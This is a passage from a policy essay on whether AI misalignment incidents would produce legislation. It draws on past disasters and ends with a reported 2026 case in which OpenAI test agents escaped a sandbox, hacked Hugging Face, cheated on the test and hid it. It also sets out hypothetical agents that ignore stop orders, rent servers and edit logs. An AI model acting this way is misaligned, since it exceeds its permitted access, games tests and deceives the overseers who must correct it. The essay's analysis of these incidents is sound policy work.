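The order of events mostly contradicts this. The NTSB asked the FAA to deal with flammable vapour in December 1996, while the FBI was still looking for a bomb. According to the FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), the agency had issued many orders to prevent sparks in fuel tanks since 1996. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required manufacturers to show that nothing in a tank could ignite the fuel.

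But new sources of ignition kept turning up. In one type of aircraft, a badly fitted screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump and cause a spark. In another, protective sleeving wore out too soon. The FAA eventually decided that it would never find every fault, and turned to reducing the oxygen in the tank so that the vapour couldn't burn. This had once seemed too expensive, but after years of research it was, as the FAA put it, "vastly cheaper than originally thought". AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety* notes that the NTSB had kept the change on its list of most wanted improvements since 2002.

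Cost and engineering therefore explain most of the delay. But Congress spent the first three months, when attention was highest, responding to the suspected bomb. If investigators had blamed the fuel tank early, the rule might have come faster, though there is no way to check this.

In 1989, a bomb aboard Avianca Flight 203 near Bogotá punctured the centre fuel tank and lit the vapour, and it was the vapour explosion, rather than the bomb itself, that broke up the aircraft. The FAA concluded that a system for controlling the vapour would have prevented that loss too. Because the rule's remedy worked whether a terrorist's bomb or a worn wire supplied the spark, officials didn't need to agree on the source, though they still had to agree that fuel vapour was a problem for them to solve.

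### West, Texas: a finding of arson

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters or other emergency responders. On 1 August President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve safety at chemical facilities (Neeley, 2017, *EPA Delays Chemical Plant Safety Rule*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then set out to strengthen its Risk Management Program, which requires companies that handle dangerous substances to plan how to prevent and respond to accidents.

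The explosion prompted the new rules, but it wasn't the only argument for them. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the EPA had recorded 2,291 fires, explosions and chemical releases at high-hazard sites between 2004 and 2013, or more than four a week.

On 11 May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had deliberately started the fire at West. It named no suspect, and its investigators had reached the finding largely by ruling out the accidental causes they considered. Barab (2017), a former senior federal workplace safety official, called the finding unproven. He also argued that how the fire started hardly mattered, because bad management of the chemicals had turned it into an explosion.

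The EPA still issued the rules in January 2017, eight months after the arson finding. Industry groups had opposed them for more than three years, complaining mainly about cost. A new administration then took office and postponed the rules before they took effect. Business Insurance's *EPA mulls delay of risk management program changes* reported that several speakers cited the finding at a hearing on a longer delay. One of them, a Mr Gupton, stressed that the fire had been a criminal act. An attempt in Congress to repeal the rules failed, according to KERA News. In June, the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) delayed them for 20 months, until February 2019.

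A federal appeals court struck down that delay, as Business Insurance's *EPA rule delaying Risk Management Program amendments vacated* reported. The judges wrote that even if arson mattered to the rules on preventing accidents, it had no bearing on the rules about emergency response, and that most of the dead at West were responders.

The EPA weakened the rules anyway in November 2019. The Texas Tribune (2019) reported that the agency's fact sheet mentioned the arson finding, but that its head, Andrew Wheeler, defended the change by citing savings of about $88 million a year and the security risks of the earlier rules. Bracewell's *From West Texas to Washington DC* (2026) describes a programme that every administration since Obama's has amended, with Democrats tightening it and Republicans loosening it. That pattern suggests that party control mattered far more than the arson finding, which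 gave opponents of the rules a better argument for a change they already wanted.

### The Flash Crash: a trader charged five years later

The Flash Crash is the closest of the three to an AI incident, because automated systems caused much of the damage and nobody seems to have intended it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points (about 9%) and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

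In September 2010, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It found that at 2:32 p.m. on May 6, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of price.

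High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then tried to get rid of them, largely by selling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The trading looked like demand, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. It also made the selling program sell faster, because the program set its pace by trading volume. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next minute would be about 900. If traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume to 50,000, the target would be about 4,500, even as the price collapsed.

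Each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. In Stone's terms, this was a mechanical cause that turned into an accident. She thought such complex explanations do badly in politics because they don't point to anyone who could take charge of the problem.

On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. They said his spoofing on the day of the crash had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and a judge later sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. It is doubtful that he caused the crash, because the joint report doesn't mention him and he had reportedly switched off his spoofing program shortly before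 the steepest part of the fall.

The arrest came much too late to change regulators' main response. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose prices moved too fast. By the end of 2012 it had approved price limits to replace the pauses, required brokers to check orders before they reached an exchange, and ordered a system for tracking orders across markets. In November 2015, seven months after the arrest, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed wider rules on automated trading, which it dropped in 2020. Trading firms had objected strongly to a provision that would have given regulators access to their source code, and their opposition probably did more to defeat the rules than anything about Sarao.

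### How much difference blame made

| | TWA Flight 800 | West, Texas | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected or convicted wrongdoer | A bomber, who didn't exist | An arsonist, never identified | A trader who admitted spoofing |
| When the blame arrived | Within hours | Three years after the event, before the final rules | Five years after the event, when the main rules existed |
| Effect on policy | Brought quick security measures | Gave opponents of the rules another argument | Very little |
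| Better explanation for slow or weak safety rules | Cost and unready technology | Cost and changes of administration | Industry opposition to the later proposal |

In these three cases, blaming a wrongdoer had the most effect when it came first. A later accusation had to compete with rules that officials had already written or adopted. The early suspicion of the pilots after the first 737 MAX crash fits this pattern, though the second crash undermined that suspicion.

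Three cases can't prove a rule. In all of them, the alternative to blaming a criminal was a familiar fault, in a fuel tank, a chemical store or a market. Officials knew these could be dangerous and had agencies to deal with them. Misalignment is less familiar, and many people doubt that it is a real category. Accusing a hacker could therefore harm an inquiry into misalignment more than suspicion of a bomber harmed the inquiry into fuel tanks.

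### Evidence that makes misalignment hard to deny

These cases suggest five things that would help misalignment survive as the accepted cause. Each makes some rival explanation harder to believe, but none is enough by itself:

| Evidence | What it makes harder to believe | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No human attacker | Misuse | An ordinary bug, or a vague instruction |
| Preserved records | Any account that the records contradict | A dispute over what the model was trying to do |
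| Independent investigators | A version written to protect the company | Honest disagreement, or investigators without full access |
| An admission by the company | The claim that critics invented the problem | A confession to the less embarrassing of two faults |
| Behaviour that contradicts instructions | That the model did what somebody asked | A failure to receive or understand the instruction |

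The lack of an attacker matters most in the first days, because it is easy to blame a human villain. As the fire at West shows, when investigators can't establish how an incident began, a later finding can attribute it to a criminal even without a suspect.

Good records let other people check an explanation of an incident. Regulators could describe 14 seconds of the Flash Crash because exchanges had stored the orders. The equivalent records for an AI agent would be its instructions, every command it ran and its written reasoning. The commands are better evidence than the reasoning, which may not match what produced the agent's behaviour.

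Independent investigators are valuable because a company has an interest in the result. Union Carbide faced billions of dollars in claims over Bhopal while it promoted its theory of sabotage. After TWA Flight 800 exploded, the NTSB could investigate the fuel tank while the FBI looked for evidence of a bomb, so the early suspicion of a bomb didn't prevent work on the alternative. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI incidents.

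A company's admission that misalignment caused an incident is persuasive when it exposes the company to lawsuits or stricter rules, but less so when the other explanation would make the company look worse. Suppose a company left a password where any visitor could read it, and its agent used the password to enter a restricted system. The company might prefer to present the incident as a research problem by talking about its model's surprising ingenuity, and say less about the password because leaving it exposed sounds incompetent.

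Behaviour that contradicts instructions is the most important evidence for distinguishing misalignment from other failures, but only if the instructions were clear. An agent that deletes files after being told to "tidy up" may have misunderstood the order. A misunderstanding is much less likely if the agent was told to leave the files alone, deleted them anyway, and then edited the log to hide it.

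The invented thief who had an agent copy hospital records shows how much a single item can matter. The agent ignored an order to stop and rented a server to keep running, but reporters would lead with the thief. In a version without the thief, a hospital administrator asks the agent to back up the records and stop at midnight. The log shows that the agent received the order, carried on after midnight and rented the server with the hospital's credit card. Outside investigators confirm the log, and the developer admits that nobody told the agent to do this. The agent behaves much the same way in both versions, but only in the second would officials find it hard to talk about anything other than its behavior.

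### Why most AI incidents have mixed causes

Real incidents are rarely as clear-cut as the second version. An AI agent can act only after somebody gives it a task, connects it to other systems and decides what it may do there. If it then gets into a system it shouldn't, somebody's security must also have failed. Nearly every case of misalignment therefore includes several human decisions that a lawyer could call mistakes.

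A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how one person can take the blame when an automated system fails. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. NTSB investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The software had malfunctioned and wasn't misaligned, but if a misaligned agent caused harm while its supervisor was inattentive, the supervisor could easily be blamed in the same way.

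Experiments suggest that ordinary people assign blame in a similar way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. In a mixed AI incident, evidence of a human mistake may therefore reduce the attention people pay to what the model did.

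*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) compared reactions to people and machines that did the same thing. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcome. If officials do the same, they will be hard on an agent that causes a disaster and forgiving towards one that disobeys but does no damage, although the disobedience may reveal just as much about how such agents will behave. Both studies asked members of the public about invented cases, so they are only weak evidence of how a legislator would react to a real one.

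### When misuse, negligence or poor security is the right answer

People who worry about misalignment can be too quick to dismiss every other explanation as an evasion. Sometimes a criminal did direct the system, and the police are the right people to respond. There is also a good argument for blaming people even when the model did something nobody asked for.

Courts and regulators assign blame partly so that somebody will pay for the harm and take more care next time. A company can pay a fine and change its practices, but a model can't pay anything, and punishing it would not make its developer more careful. If officials accept that "the AI did it", they may let the responsible people go unpunished.

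Air Canada tried something close to this defence. Its website's chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a person or a chatbot had produced it.

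Security experts can also make a practical case that investigators should focus more on an agent's access than on its aims. Suppose an agent reaches a payroll database because an administrator gave it access to every system in the company. Removing that access would have prevented the incident whether the agent was misaligned, confused or controlled by a hacker, and it would have cost very little. Barab makes a similar argument about West, that it matters much less who starts a fire if the fertiliser is stored safely.

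This argument is probably right about most incidents involving today's agents. It is weaker when the model works to defeat the remedy, which fertiliser can't do. If the company removes the agent's access and the agent then persuades an employee to restore it, or finds another route to the database, poor security no longer fully explains the incident. The same is true if similar behaviour appears at several companies with good security, since they are unlikely to have all made the same careless mistake.

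An incident can also be blamed on both negligence and misalignment. In Stone's scheme, negligence is a story of inadvertence, in which someone should have known better. "The developer released an agent that it knew would ignore orders" accuses the developer of being negligent about misalignment. Officials who accept that accusation have to ask what a careful developer would have done, which leads to rules on training, testing and monitoring. If they instead blame a customer for choosing a weak password, the only result is better passwords.

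A forecaster can therefore judge whether officials are blaming misuse or misalignment by the remedy they propose. If they propose longer prison sentences for hackers, the 5% starting estimate for binding law on misalignment is too high. The estimate should rise if they propose making developers prove that an agent will stop when told to, even if the bill is labeled as cybersecurity and doesn't contain the word "misalignment".

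## Fourth question: would attention lead to law?

Suppose everyone accepts the second version of the hospital story, in which the agent carried on after midnight and rented a server against its instructions. A senator wants a law that makes developers prove their agents will stop when told to. She needs a drafted proposal, because somebody has to turn "will stop when told to" into a test that a company can pass or fail, which can take engineers and lawyers months. She needs a committee or agency with clear authority over the subject, or lawmakers will spend the first months arguing about whose bill it is. She also needs sponsors who control a committee's calendar, and opponents who disagree with each other or are embarrassed by the incident.

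According to research that Signé summarises, proposals also do better when they are technically feasible, affordable and consistent with prevailing values, and when the governing party is known for the issue. Feasibility may be the hardest of these conditions for a misalignment bill to meet. Models may behave differently when tested, so the senator's experts might have to tell her that no available test proves what her bill demands.

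### Why the time is short

The economist Anthony Downs described how public concern rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
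3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and some newer issue reaches the second stage.
5. The issue stays in limbo with occasional revivals, though agencies and programmes that date from the second stage usually survive.

The senator's best chance is in the second stage, so her opponents will want to reach the third before she gets a vote. Birkland describes this as a deliberate strategy, in which one side hurries to attach its proposal to the event and the other delays until people are thinking about costs. The hospital agent's developer could ask for a six-month study without having to defend what the agent did. By the time the study appeared, hospital managers would be telling Congress that the new test would take away a tool their nurses relied on.

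Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through the whole cycle if it hurt only a minority, its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and it was not exciting in itself. The first two conditions fit AI well at present. The third fits less well because AI is more exciting than most subjects, but it does fit a dispute about how to test whether software obeys a stop order.

Downs argued from examples and gave no measurements, so the senator can't use his stages to estimate how many weeks she has. Governments can also pass laws long after the public has stopped paying attention, as happened in Europe after the Seveso accident.

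### Seveso: almost six years to a directive

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reactor overheated at a factory in Meda, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, which is highly poisonous. The cloud drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. Officials didn't learn for more than a week that it contained dioxin, and evacuations began about two weeks after the release. Nobody died at the time, but about 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals to keep the poison out of food.

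Britain was already discussing part of the solution. After an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in June 1974, the government set up a committee of experts on major hazards, which recommended in 1976 that companies notify the authorities of dangerous sites. The European Commission drew on the British work when it proposed a directive in 1979. The member states adopted it on 24 June 1982, almost six years after the Seveso accident. It required companies to identify their major hazards, take precautions and prepare emergency plans, and governments to make sure that people living nearby knew what to do.

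The directive needed the agreement of every member state, which explains much of the delay. But a proposal from the Commission doesn't lapse at an election, and its officials could keep working on this one after newspapers had lost interest. The American senator would not have that advantage, because her bill would expire at the end of a two-year Congress.

Governments widened the law in response to later accidents. They amended it in 1987 and 1988, after Bhopal and a warehouse fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine. In 1996 they replaced it with a directive that also covered how companies manage safety and how close to dangerous sites people may build. They extended the new directive in 2003 after three more accidents, including an explosion in Toulouse that killed about 30 people at a site the directive already covered. The present version dates from 2012.

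Governments therefore kept nearly all of the text, but it was slow to take effect. The states had until January 1984 to put the first directive into national law, and several were late. Italy, where the accident had happened, did so only in May 1988.

### The 2025 collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

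There had been thousands of near misses. The NTSB looked at about 944,100 commercial flights to and from the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. It found more than 15,200 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 13 a day and one for every 62 flights, according to Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025). On 85 occasions they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to the FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026).

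Insurance Journal's *Army Pausing Helicopter Flights Near DC Airport After Close Calls* (2025) reported that FAA officials said they had analysed every close call but missed the trend. The helicopter route itself was dangerous. After the crash, the NTSB (2025) pointed out that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit might pass only 75 feet below an airliner approaching one of the runways. One earlier near miss led to a working group, which recommended moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

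A technical remedy was available as well. Aircraft in busy airspace must generally broadcast their position, using a system called ADS-B Out. A receiver called ADS-B In shows pilots the aircraft around them, but the law doesn't require one. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators that her agency had urged the FAA in 2008 to adopt ADS-B In. She said the receiver would have given the jet's pilots 59 seconds of warning before the collision instead of 19.5, and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds instead of none (Homendy, 2026, *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*).

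So Congress had a clear cause, a tested remedy, the support of a respected agency and the bereaved families at its hearings. On 17 December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the receivers and limit the military's exemptions from broadcasting. The Pentagon had supported the bill but reversed its position the day before the House voted in February, citing cost and security. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, but the fast-track procedure required two-thirds, so the bill failed by one vote. *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Republican chairmen of two House committees opposed the bill and backed their own, the ALERT Act.

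The House passed the ALERT Act by 396 to 10 on 15 April, according to the Aircraft Electronics Association's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*. Both chambers had then voted overwhelmingly for reform, but for different bills, and they did not agree on the rules for civilian aircraft until November. They announced a compromise on military aircraft on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the crash. Congress had not yet voted on it, but Newsday's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that leaders expected to add it to a large year-end package. Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026) reported that operators would have until the end of 2031 to install the receivers, and that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the investigation were still open.

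This is a discouraging precedent for AI legislation. The ROTOR Act's main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, chaired the committee responsible for aviation, but that gave him no control over the House. The bill's most important opponent was part of the government. Investigators had found fault with the Army, but the crash didn't discredit that opponent enough to stop it from blocking the bill. Any AI bill that affected military systems could face the same opponent.

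### The 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and within days credit markets around the world had almost stopped working. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue on 3 October, less than three weeks later. President Obama did not sign the reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, until 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse.

Several main parts of the Dodd-Frank Act were older than the 2008 financial crisis. Brooksley Born had raised the issue of derivatives oversight in 1998. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, had proposed an agency to protect people from dangerous mortgages and credit cards, as another agency protects them from dangerous toasters. The act created such an agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A proposed ban on banks trading for their own profit came later, from Paul Volcker,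 a former Federal Reserve chairman, and was added to the bill in 2010.

The sponsors, Senator Chris Dodd and Representative Barney Frank, chaired the two committees in charge of banking, and their party held both chambers and the presidency. The banks opposing them had rarely been so unpopular. Many large banks had just taken public money, and in April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Goldman Sachs of misleading investors about mortgage securities. The Senate passed its bill five weeks later. Even so, car dealers won an exemption from the new bureau, and the final Senate vote was 60 to 39, with 60 votes needed to end debate.

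The banks recovered their influence as public anger faded. In December 2014 Congress used a spending bill to repeal most of a rule that would have moved some derivatives out of banks with insured deposits. In May 2018 it raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that weaker rules and gentler supervision after 2018 had contributed. But the 2018 law left most of Dodd-Frank in place, which fits Downs's view that institutions outlast the attention that produced them.

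### What separates the three cases

| | Seveso | Washington collision | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from event to law | Almost 6 years | No law after more than 22 months | 22 months |
| Proposal that already existed | British plans to identify dangerous sites | ADS-B In, which the NTSB had urged since 2008 | Oversight of derivatives; a consumer agency |
| Who could move it | The European Commission | Committee chairmen, who backed rival bills | Two committee chairmen from the governing party |
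| Main obstacle | Every member state had to agree | The Pentagon, and two competing bills | Bank lobbying, and the need for 60 Senate votes |
| What was lost later | Years, through late national laws | Not yet law; receivers not due until the end of 2031 | A derivatives rule in 2014; stricter supervision of many mid-sized banks in 2018 |

All three cases had a ready proposal, so having one can't explain why some laws came sooner than others. The difference seems to be how many people could block the bill. Dodd-Frank was far more complicated than a requirement to install receivers, yet Congress passed it in the time it spent failing to finish the simpler bill, because one party controlled every stage and Dodd-Frank's likely opponents were discredited.

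Like other famous disasters, these cases are a better guide to how long a law takes than to how often one follows. American legislators needed about two years even with most conditions in their favour. A forecaster who applies the 5% starting estimate should therefore wait at least two years before concluding that an incident has failed to produce a statute. The AI bills that stalled in Congress in 2026 may matter more as drafts to use after a later incident than as responses to an earlier one.

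### Responses that miss the cause

A law can pass quickly without fixing the problem. The simplest check is to imagine the incident again with the new law in force. Many responses to disasters fail this check, but requiring ADS-B In passes if Homendy's figures are right, because both crews would have had most of a minute to react.

Some responses are symbolic, showing that officials care without committing anyone to anything. The working group on helicopters at Reagan National gave good advice, but it turned out to be symbolic because nobody had to follow that advice. After an AI incident, the equivalent might be an advisory council, or a pledge in which companies promise to do what they already say they do.

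Other rules are too specific to the last incident. After a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, American airport staff began making passengers take off their shoes, and continued until 2025. But plotters British police arrested in 2006 had planned to hide explosives in drink bottles, and a man on a flight to Detroit in 2009 hid his in his underwear. If Congress responded to the hospital incident by banning agents from using hospital credit cards, the next agent might sign up for a free trial instead.

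Making developers pay for harm, as Senator Hawley proposed in September 2026, is a more serious idea. It gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand its models. It works badly by itself when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm and the developer's expected loss are very different:

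$$0.01 \times \$1{,}000\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ billion} \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$0.1\text{ billion}$$

Removing the risk would be worth up to $10 billion, but the developer has a financial reason to spend only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though insurers can also pay only so much. Liability also does nothing about the agent that quietly disabled a safety check, because there was no victim to bring a lawsuit.

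Governments may also react to a frightening technology by building more of it. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the United States created a space agency and a military research agency and put large sums into scientific education. That was a reasonable response to a rival's lead. After an AI incident, the same reaction could produce a large programme of AI for defence, which might help against hackers but would do little to make the developers' own agents obey. Such a programme could easily pass first and use up the available attention.

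### Whether crisis laws should expire

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks legislators should distrust everything they pass in a crisis. She made this case against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2005 and extended it to Dodd-Frank in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argues that Congress has to act before anyone knows what caused the crisis or what the remedies will do. Members can't risk looking idle, so they adopt proposals that advocates have had ready for years, whether or not these have much to do with the crisis. She concluded from earlier research that several of Sarbanes-Oxley's main requirements were unlikely to improve how companies behaved. Such laws are hard to repeal because American government has many veto points.

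Romano therefore wants crisis laws to expire after about five or six years unless Congress votes to renew them. By then, researchers would have had time to learn what worked. She would also give regulators wide power to grant exemptions in the meantime.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He accepted that crisis laws are often clumsy but denied that Congress could pass better ones in calm periods, because it then passes nothing the industry strongly opposes. Banks are few, rich and always paying attention, while investors and taxpayers are many and organise only when they have just lost money. Regulation therefore tightens after a crash and loosens as people forget it. An expiry date would make the loosening automatic, since the banks would only have to block a vote to renew the law.

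Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about which mistake is harder to correct. Romano fears that a bad law will last for decades, while Coffee fears that a good one will not last until the next crisis. The history of Dodd-Frank since they wrote favours Coffee, because Congress weakened the law twice even though it had no expiry date. The evidence on expiry dates is mixed. Congress set 16 provisions of the USA Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006, but three surveillance powers with later deadlines lapsed in 2020. The deadlines forced a debate, and the outcome depended on who still cared about the issue.

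Romano's argument is in one way stronger for AI than for banking, because mortgages change slowly, while a rule that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could cover the wrong companies within a few years. Coffee's argument is stronger too, because AI developers are also few and rich, and the people an AI disaster might harm don't yet know who they are. A law could meet both objections by staying in force while requiring a regulator to update its thresholds on a fixed schedule. The regulator would need enough expertise to do this and enough independence to resist lobbying for higher thresholds.

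### Why an order can come faster than a statute

After the Washington collision, the FAA acted without waiting for Congress. Its first flight restriction kept most helicopters away from the river beside the airport and effectively closed the helicopter route there. On 13 March 2025, two days after the NTSB made urgent recommendations, the FAA formally removed the most dangerous part of the route. In January 2026 it made the restrictions permanent without the usual period of public comment, on the grounds that a delay could lead to another collision.

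An agency can move this fast when Congress has already given it the power it needs. The FAA, for example, closed airspace without a new vote in Congress. A president can also sign an executive order, which directs federal agencies, in an afternoon. Agency actions and executive orders both count as policy change if they are binding, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of an order separately from the chance of a statute, and usually put it higher.

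But no American agency has the kind of authority over AI models that the FAA has over aircraft. Officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Using laws this way is likely to draw lawsuits, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Neither an agency nor a president can create new crimes or spend money that Congress hasn't approved.

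Orders are also easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden used a Korean War-era law on defence production to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. An agency rule is harder to repeal than an order, but Congress can override it. In December 2025, while the FAA's restrictions were still temporary, the House passed a defence bill with a provision that would let military helicopters train near Reagan National again. The NTSB strongly opposed it (Roth, 2025, *NTSB Says Defense Bill Threatens Reagan National Airport Safety*). A year later the Army planned to resume training flights there, but on 1 December 2026 it agreed to wait (Shepardson, 2026, *Army agrees to delay resumption of Washington-area helicopter flights*).

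A quick agency order can make a statute less likely, because legislators can say that someone has dealt with the problem. That didn't happen after the Washington collision. The FAA had closed only one route at one airport, and the victims' families kept going to the Capitol to ask about all the others. The people harmed by a misaligned agent might be scattered customers who don't know each other, and it is much less clear who would lobby Congress for them.

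## A worked example: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it and nobody was hurt, but American officials were still dealing with the incident that winter. That makes it a good test of the four questions.

### What the agents did

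OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It told agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing so. The agents got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet, broke into Hugging Face and took solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it.

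METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. He also testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

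By the rough test for officials, this was misalignment, because the agents succeeded at something nobody had set them to do. One could call it a hacking test that worked too well, but OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to hack another company or hide their cheating.

### How officials found out

OpenAI had at least two early warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Officials don't seem to have known about either warning until after the break-in.

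Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Anthropic then searched its records and reported three similar incidents, and Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from that week, judges Anthropic's incidents less serious than OpenAI's.

The answer to the first question is therefore yes, but mainly because there was an outside victim. California's reporting law hadn't required OpenAI to tell anyone. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, which they also broke into, officials might have heard nothing, and Anthropic would have had less reason to go through its records. Senator Andy Kim said at the September hearing that he worried many incidents never become public.

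### The American response, by date

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What they cited |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | The break-in |
| 3 August | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing | The break-in |
| 3 August | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records | The break-in, and earlier red flags inside OpenAI |
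| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI | The break-in |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry | The break-in, and warnings from AI company staff |
| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks | The break-in |
| 15 September | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill | Agents hacking public websites and systems |
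| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue agents | Mainly the break-in |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | The break-in and other incidents |

The letters of 3 August came from both political parties and from federal and state officials. The House subcommittee's leaders questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its tests. The attorneys general were harsher, writing that the company had "unleashed" an experimental AI without reasonable controls.

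OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal law usually depends on proving what a person intended, which is difficult when an agent acts by itself. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody proves that it was careless. But he proposed it for injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident.

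### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably done much of the work beforehand. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the definition as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That is close to the definition of misalignment, although Lieu preferred to say that a model had "gone rogue".

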